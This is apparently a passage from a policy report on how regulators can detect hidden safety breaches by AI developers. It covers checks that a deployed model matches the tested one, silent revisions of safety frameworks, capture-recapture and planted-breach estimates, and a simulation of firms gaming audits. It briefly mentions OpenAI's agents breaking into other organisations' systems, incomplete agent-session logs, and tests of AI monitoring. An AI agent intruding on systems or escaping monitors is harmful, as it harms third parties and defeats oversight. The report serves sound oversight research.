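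A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a reviewer needs many of them. Suppose the tested model refused a dangerous request 98% of the time. If the public version is the same model, the reviewer should expect about four failures in 200 attempts. A version that refuses only 90% of the time would fail about 20 times, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, but one that refuses 97% of the time would fail about six times, which could easily be chance.

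In 2024, Irena Gao and colleagues used a statistical comparison of this kind to test 31 services that offered access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the version Meta had released. Those services were not necessarily cheating, since a company may compress a model to save money. The comparison was possible because anyone can download the original Llama models. For a private model, the reviewer would need a trusted copy or a large set of answers saved from the original test.

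Comparing hashes is a more exact check. The tester records the hash of the model file, and a reviewer later confirms that the file loaded on the live servers has the same hash. This requires access to the servers, or chips that can reliably report what they are running. The hash does not cover the settings around the model, such as its filters, so the reviewer should check those too. If only staff use the model, the reviewer cannot test it through a customer account and needs access inside the company.

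### Comparing old promises with new ones

Developers also change the promises that reviewers judge them against. To measure how openly they do so, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, some from the Internet Archive, along with each developer's explanation of its revisions.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 entries. Each entry records a commitment and whether it was unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covered, how binding it was or what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

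Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation. They contained 392 material changes.

| What the developer's explanation revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that this commitment, or commitments of this kind, had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

The other four revisions were xAI's, which came with no explanation at all.

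Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In their explanations, developers omitted or only partly identified 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI progress. It dropped the number in the new version, while describing its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement.

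Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. That revision contained 86 material changes, and the explanation gave no sign of 27 of them. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and performed all the reliability checks, so no human other than Zhu independently coded the changes. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether an explanation had announced a change fully or only partly, but matched much more closely on which changes it had left out entirely. The results also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the share that explanations failed to identify fully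 fell from 64% to 49%. An omission may also reflect a careless summary rather than an attempt to hide something.

California requires developers to publish a justification for any material change to their safety framework, and the European Code of Practice requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. A general statement can satisfy either rule without identifying every commitment that changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. The European AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it could compare the versions itself.

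Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. Two of the nine included material changes. A regulator could catch such edits by keeping a dated copy of every version.

### Channels that fail together

Suppose a regulator has three channels for finding hidden breaches, such as staff reports, audits and compute accounting, and each catches 30% of them. If the channels are independent, all three miss a breach 34% of the time (0.7³), so together they catch about 66%. If all three depend on the same company log, and each catches exactly the breaches recorded in it, together they still catch only 30%.

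Many real arrangements would fall between these extremes. Suppose the log records 60% of breaches, and each channel independently has a 50% chance of noticing any breach in the log. Each channel alone still catches 30% of breaches. The three together catch 53%, and adding more channels that use the same log could not raise that above 60%. The last column of the table shows the penalty needed to deter a breach worth $20 million if the company forfeits its gain when caught.

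| How the three channels are related | Chance that at least one catches a breach | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 66% | About $10 million |
| All use a log that records 60% of breaches | 53% | About $18 million |
| All catch exactly the same breaches | 30% | About $47 million |

A shared log can be incomplete even when no employee has tampered with it. OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face incident had such gaps. An auditor, an investigator with a subpoena and a worried employee would all have missed the same activity if they had relied on those transcripts.

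Independence also affects how much a second alarm adds to the evidence. Suppose 10% of developers are hiding a serious breach, and each channel raises an alarm for 30% of guilty developers and 5% of innocent ones. After an alarm from one channel, the chance that the developer is guilty is 40%. A second alarm from an independent channel raises it to 80%. If the second alarm comes from the same log entry as the first, the chance stays at 40%. More channels also produce more false alarms. With three independent channels, about 14% of innocent developers would face at least one false alarm, so a regulator should investigate an alarm before punishing anyone.

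Channels that rely on separate records can still miss the same breaches, because some breaches are hard for every channel to find. Suppose each of three channels catches 55% of the easier half of breaches but only 5% of the harder half. Each catches 30% on average, but together they catch 53%, compared with 66% if every breach were equally hard to find, and they miss 86% of the harder ones. A regulator should choose channels with different weaknesses. Compute accounting won't detect a skipped safety test, which uses no computing power, but several employees may know about it. A secret training run by three loyal engineers may never produce a whistleblower, but it could show up in the electricity bill.

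## Estimating how many breaches go undetected

A regulator with several good channels may still record very few breaches, either because developers behave well or because the channels miss most breaches. The same ambiguity arises in American tax data. Random audits detect extremely little evasion among the richest 0.1% of taxpayers, according to Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*. But Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, found that these audits miss evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxable as their owners' income.

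### Recorded and true rates

If reviewers never raise false alarms, then

recorded rate = true rate × detection probability.

When every developer gets a review, the detection probability is the chance that a review reveals an existing breach. If two reviews in ten find a breach, the true breach rate is 50% if reviews reveal 40% of breaches, and 25% if they reveal 80%.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the recorded rate doubles from one year to the next, developers may be behaving worse, or reviewers may have become twice as good at finding breaches. In the second case, the regulator could appear to be losing control even though its reviews have improved.

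Clean results are weak evidence of compliance when reviews miss many breaches. If a share r of developers are hiding a breach and reviews detect 40% of breaches, the chance that ten reviews all find nothing is (1 − 0.4r)^10. This falls below 5% only when r is above about 65%, so ten clean reviews cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that about 65% of developers are hiding a breach.

| Chance that a review reveals a breach | Highest true rate that ten clean reviews cannot exclude | Clean reviews needed to exclude a true rate of 10% |
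|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 149 |
| 40% | 65% | 74 |
| 80% | 32% | 36 |
| 100% | 26% | 29 |

If six developers are each reviewed once a year, 74 reviews would take more than twelve years. A reviewer who missed a breach once might well miss it again.

In the table, each review is a draw from a large pool of companies. If a regulator cares only about six particular developers and reviews them all, the calculation changes but the conclusion is similar. Suppose each review has a 40% chance of finding a breach if there is one. If five of the six developers were hiding a breach, there would still be an 8% chance (0.6⁵) that all six reviews came back clean. If each review had an 80% chance instead, six clean reviews would make it unlikely that more than one developer was hiding a breach.

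To work out the true rate of breaches from the recorded rate, a regulator has to estimate how many its reviewers miss. It can try this in at least four ways.

### Auditing at random

Until the late 1960s, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had little idea how common tax violations were. Its regular audits were not a reliable guide because the agency had selected which returns to examine, as Long (1985) explains in *The Impact of Information on Law Enforcement*. The IRS then audited a random sample of about 50,000 returns and used the results to estimate what it would find if it audited everyone.

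A random sample removes the bias in choosing whom to audit, but auditors still miss things. In a 1976 study, IRS auditors worked without the documents that third parties such as employers and banks send to the agency. The IRS later compared the auditors' findings with those documents. According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, the auditors had missed $2.28 of unreported income for every dollar they found, so they had found only about 30% of the unreported income that appeared in the documents.

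The IRS now corrects for income its examiners miss by comparing their results. If one examiner finds an average of $1,000 in unreported income per return and another finds $500 on similar returns, the second is probably missing at least half. The IRS estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return. This raised its estimate of the tax that individuals failed to report from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

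The correction assumes that the best examiner finds every violation and accuses nobody wrongly. If no examiner can find offshore accounts, the corrected figure will omit them. If the examiner who finds the most is too quick to see violations, the figure will be too high. IRS officials told GAO that they did not know whether the method overestimates or underestimates the total.

It also needs a lot of data. An examiner typically has to audit at least 15 returns with the same kind of income before the IRS can estimate that examiner's ability, and the annual sample has shrunk from 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000. The estimates also rely on old data. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projections for 2022 still drew on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Estimates based on data that old would be useless for monitoring AI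 developers.

A regulator with six developers could review them all, so choosing companies at random would add little to its estimate. At one review per developer each year, completing 15 reviews would also take two and a half years. Random sampling is much more useful inside a company. Suppose a reviewer draws 300 of a developer's AI agent sessions at random and finds that monitors covered every one. If the reviewer's check always reveals a gap, the reviewer can be 95% confident that monitors missed fewer than 1% of sessions. If the check reveals only 40% of gaps, that limit rises to 2.5%. Both figures apply only to sessions in the log the reviewer sampled.

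A regulator could easily copy the 1976 study. It could withhold a cloud provider's records from the reviewers until they had finished, then use those records to count the large computing jobs they had missed. The repeat measurements in Gujarat checked auditors in much the same way.

### Comparing two reviews of the same developer

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have adapted this method to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

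Suppose two teams review the same developer without talking to each other. One finds eight breaches, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's eight, so it seems to find about half of all breaches. If its six findings are half of the total, there are 12 breaches. The teams found ten different breaches between them, so both missed about two. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ breaches and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

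N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version that statisticians prefer for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. Here this formula gives 11.6.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the regulator counts two findings as the same breach. One team might report "incomplete monitoring" and the other "an agent that the logs omit". If the regulator decides that these are the same breach, the overlap rises from four to five and the estimate falls to 9.6 breaches, of which the teams have missed less than one. If it instead decides that two findings it had matched are different breaches, the overlap falls to three and the estimate rises to 16, of which they have missed five. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises this problem for software testing, where it is often unclear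 whether two crashes come from one flaw.

The formula also assumes that the teams work independently and that all breaches are equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if both teams read the same folder, because they will tend to find the same breaches, and too high if they divide the work, because their findings will overlap very little. False findings also raise the estimate, because the other team is unlikely to repeat them.

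Breaches that neither team can find are the biggest problem. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared tools that search web applications for exposed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Every tool missed 27 of the 194 known credentials, and only people searching by hand found them. When two review teams use the same logs, a large overlap in their findings can hide a similar blind spot.

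A small overlap can be ambiguous too. In an IRS pilot, two groups of examiners looked at returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different potential problems. Both groups may have missed many others, or each may have looked for the problems it knew best.

This method can work with six developers, or even one, because it counts breaches rather than companies, but it needs a fair number of breaches. If both teams find nothing, the second formula gives an estimate of zero, even if the reviews were poor. The method therefore works much better for common faults, such as missing log entries, than for a single concealed model. It also needs two separate teams, whereas METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI together. IRS officials told GAO that they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, so a law on AI audits should expressly allow a second review.

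### Planting breaches

A regulator can measure a reviewer's detection rate directly by planting breaches and counting how many the reviewer finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same practice in software development, where a company inserts flaws to check how well its security testers find them.

Suppose a regulator arranges 20 harmless breaches across six developers, such as a missing test result or an agent that runs unmonitored in a sealed environment. A reviewer finds 12 of them, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If the same reviewer also finds six real breaches, there are probably about ten in total. But with a sample of only 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the total between about 7 and 17. The range is wider still because chance also affects how many of the real breaches the reviewer finds.

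The estimate assumes that planted breaches are as hard to find as real ones. This is doubtful when someone is deliberately hiding the real ones. An executive hiding a real breach can delete messages and prepare staff for interviews, while the person who plants an artificial one will probably do much less. These tests are therefore likely to overstate how many concealed breaches a reviewer would catch. They are more reliable for faults that nobody is trying to hide.

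An employee of the developer usually has to help plant the breach and could warn the reviewer. The regulator could limit such leaks by telling only one or two employees about the planted breaches. A developer might also claim that a real breach was a planted one, which the regulator could prevent by keeping a sealed list of the planted breaches from the start.

The regulator can plant as many breaches as it can safely manage, so having few developers is not much of an obstacle. METR ran a related test by attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, though this measured the company's own monitors rather than an outside reviewer.

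### Learning from a sudden rise in scrutiny

The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave economists a way to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected. After the scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and investors also examined these companies much more closely. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies, counting frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. These frauds began before the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them.

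Suppose fraud is found at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, normal scrutiny detects one fraud in three.

Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
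| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate of the detection rate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to expose those kinds of misconduct. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that somebody later exposed. Dividing by 33% gives a true rate of about 10%. Using the 47% detection rate estimated from securities lawsuits themselves, the true rate would be about 7%. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled the lawsuits before a court decided them.

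Dyck and colleagues also tested whether Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with. They compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They then repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference.

It is less plausible that the scrutiny exposed every fraud. If it exposed only some, fewer than one in three frauds are normally detected, so Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate of hidden fraud as a minimum.

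Even with more than 2,700 companies, the confidence interval is wide enough to matter for policy. If the chance of detection is 33%, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of about $40 million for a breach that gains the company $20 million, assuming it forfeits that gain when caught. At the ends of the interval, the required penalty is $24 million or $63 million.

The same comparison would not work with six AI developers. Six is too few, and a developer usually comes under scrutiny because of its own conduct, whereas Andersen's clients came under suspicion because of their auditor. OpenAI attracted attention in 2026 because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so finding more breaches there than at its rivals would not show how much the rivals were hiding.

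A regulator could instead increase scrutiny deliberately. Each year, it could pick one developer at random and investigate, exceptionally thoroughly, a period that ordinary reviewers had already covered. If the ordinary reviewers had found two breaches and the investigation found those two and four more, ordinary review caught at most a third. This compares two levels of scrutiny at the same company, so it doesn't matter whether that company is typical of the industry. Several such investigations would give a rough estimate of how many breaches ordinary reviews miss, excluding those that even a thorough investigation can't find.

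### Monitoring a firm that games its reports

Detection rates estimated from past reviews may not hold once a developer learns how the reviewer works. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this problem. In each of 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports, a firm reports a single figure, which could be the share of its AI agents' activity that monitors cover. An auditor checks some rounds and raises an alarm if the reported figure differs from the true one by more than chance would explain.

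In the main tests, the firm overstates the figure by five percentage points, reporting 55%, for example, when the true share is 50%. If the report is based on 1,000 cases, the auditor allows for an error of about 3 points and catches the lie. The auditor misses the same lie when there are only 100 cases, because it then allows for an error of nearly 10 points.

The table shows how many rounds passed, on average, before the auditor caught the firm.

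| Audit schedule | Firm always overstates | Firm overstates only when it expects no audit | Firm overstates and shrinks the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Four random rounds, known to the firm | 1.3 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | 2.0 | Never caught | 2.0 |
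| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious result | 4.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Four random rounds, kept secret | 1.3 | 2.1 | Not tested |

Keeping the audit schedule secret made the biggest difference. When the firm knew which four rounds the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those and overstated in the other eight, so the auditor found no false reports in six years. When the auditor kept the same kind of schedule secret, the firm had to guess which rounds would be checked, and the auditor caught it in every run.

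A minimum sample size stopped the firm from using weak evidence to avoid detection, but it would also flag an honest firm that had few cases to report. Compared with an audit every third round, escalation halved misreporting in unaudited rounds when the firm always overstated. It made no difference when the firm was honest whenever it expected an audit, because the auditor never saw a reason to escalate. When the firm shrank its sample, escalation led to more audits, but the lie still fell within the allowed error each time.

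Burnat and Davidson also tested a firm that delayed bad news by two rounds and one that picked the best of five defensible estimates. With audits every third round, the auditor took an average of 2.7 rounds to catch the firm that picked its estimates. But the same alarm threshold would wrongly flag an honest firm in about 5% of audits, which means about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm over four audits. A stricter threshold largely prevented false alarms but delayed detection to 4.2 rounds.

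No single design worked against every tactic. A secret random schedule with a minimum sample size looks like the best combination, although Burnat and Davidson did not test the two together.

### How far to trust a simulation

The simulated auditor learns the true figure whenever it checks a round. A real reviewer often cannot, so the detection times are probably too short. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the lie and the sample sizes to make the tactics work, rather than estimating them from real companies. The simulated firm follows fixed instructions and has no profits or penalties to weigh. The results therefore cannot show how often developers would use these tactics or how many breaches a regulator would miss.

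The designs' failures in the table are more trustworthy than their successes. For example, the firm beats audits when it knows their dates because of the rules of the game, so that result does not depend on realistic numbers. A success shows only that a design beat the tactics tested, and a real developer could invent others.

Simulations with more realistic actors have limits too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI companies, evaluators, customers and regulators, with language models making some of the organisations' decisions. In the simulation, keeping tests private brought most test scores closer to what customers experienced but moved a few further away. Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. A regulator could use such simulations to find weaknesses in a monitoring plan cheaply, then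 use planted breaches to check whether real reviewers have the same weaknesses.
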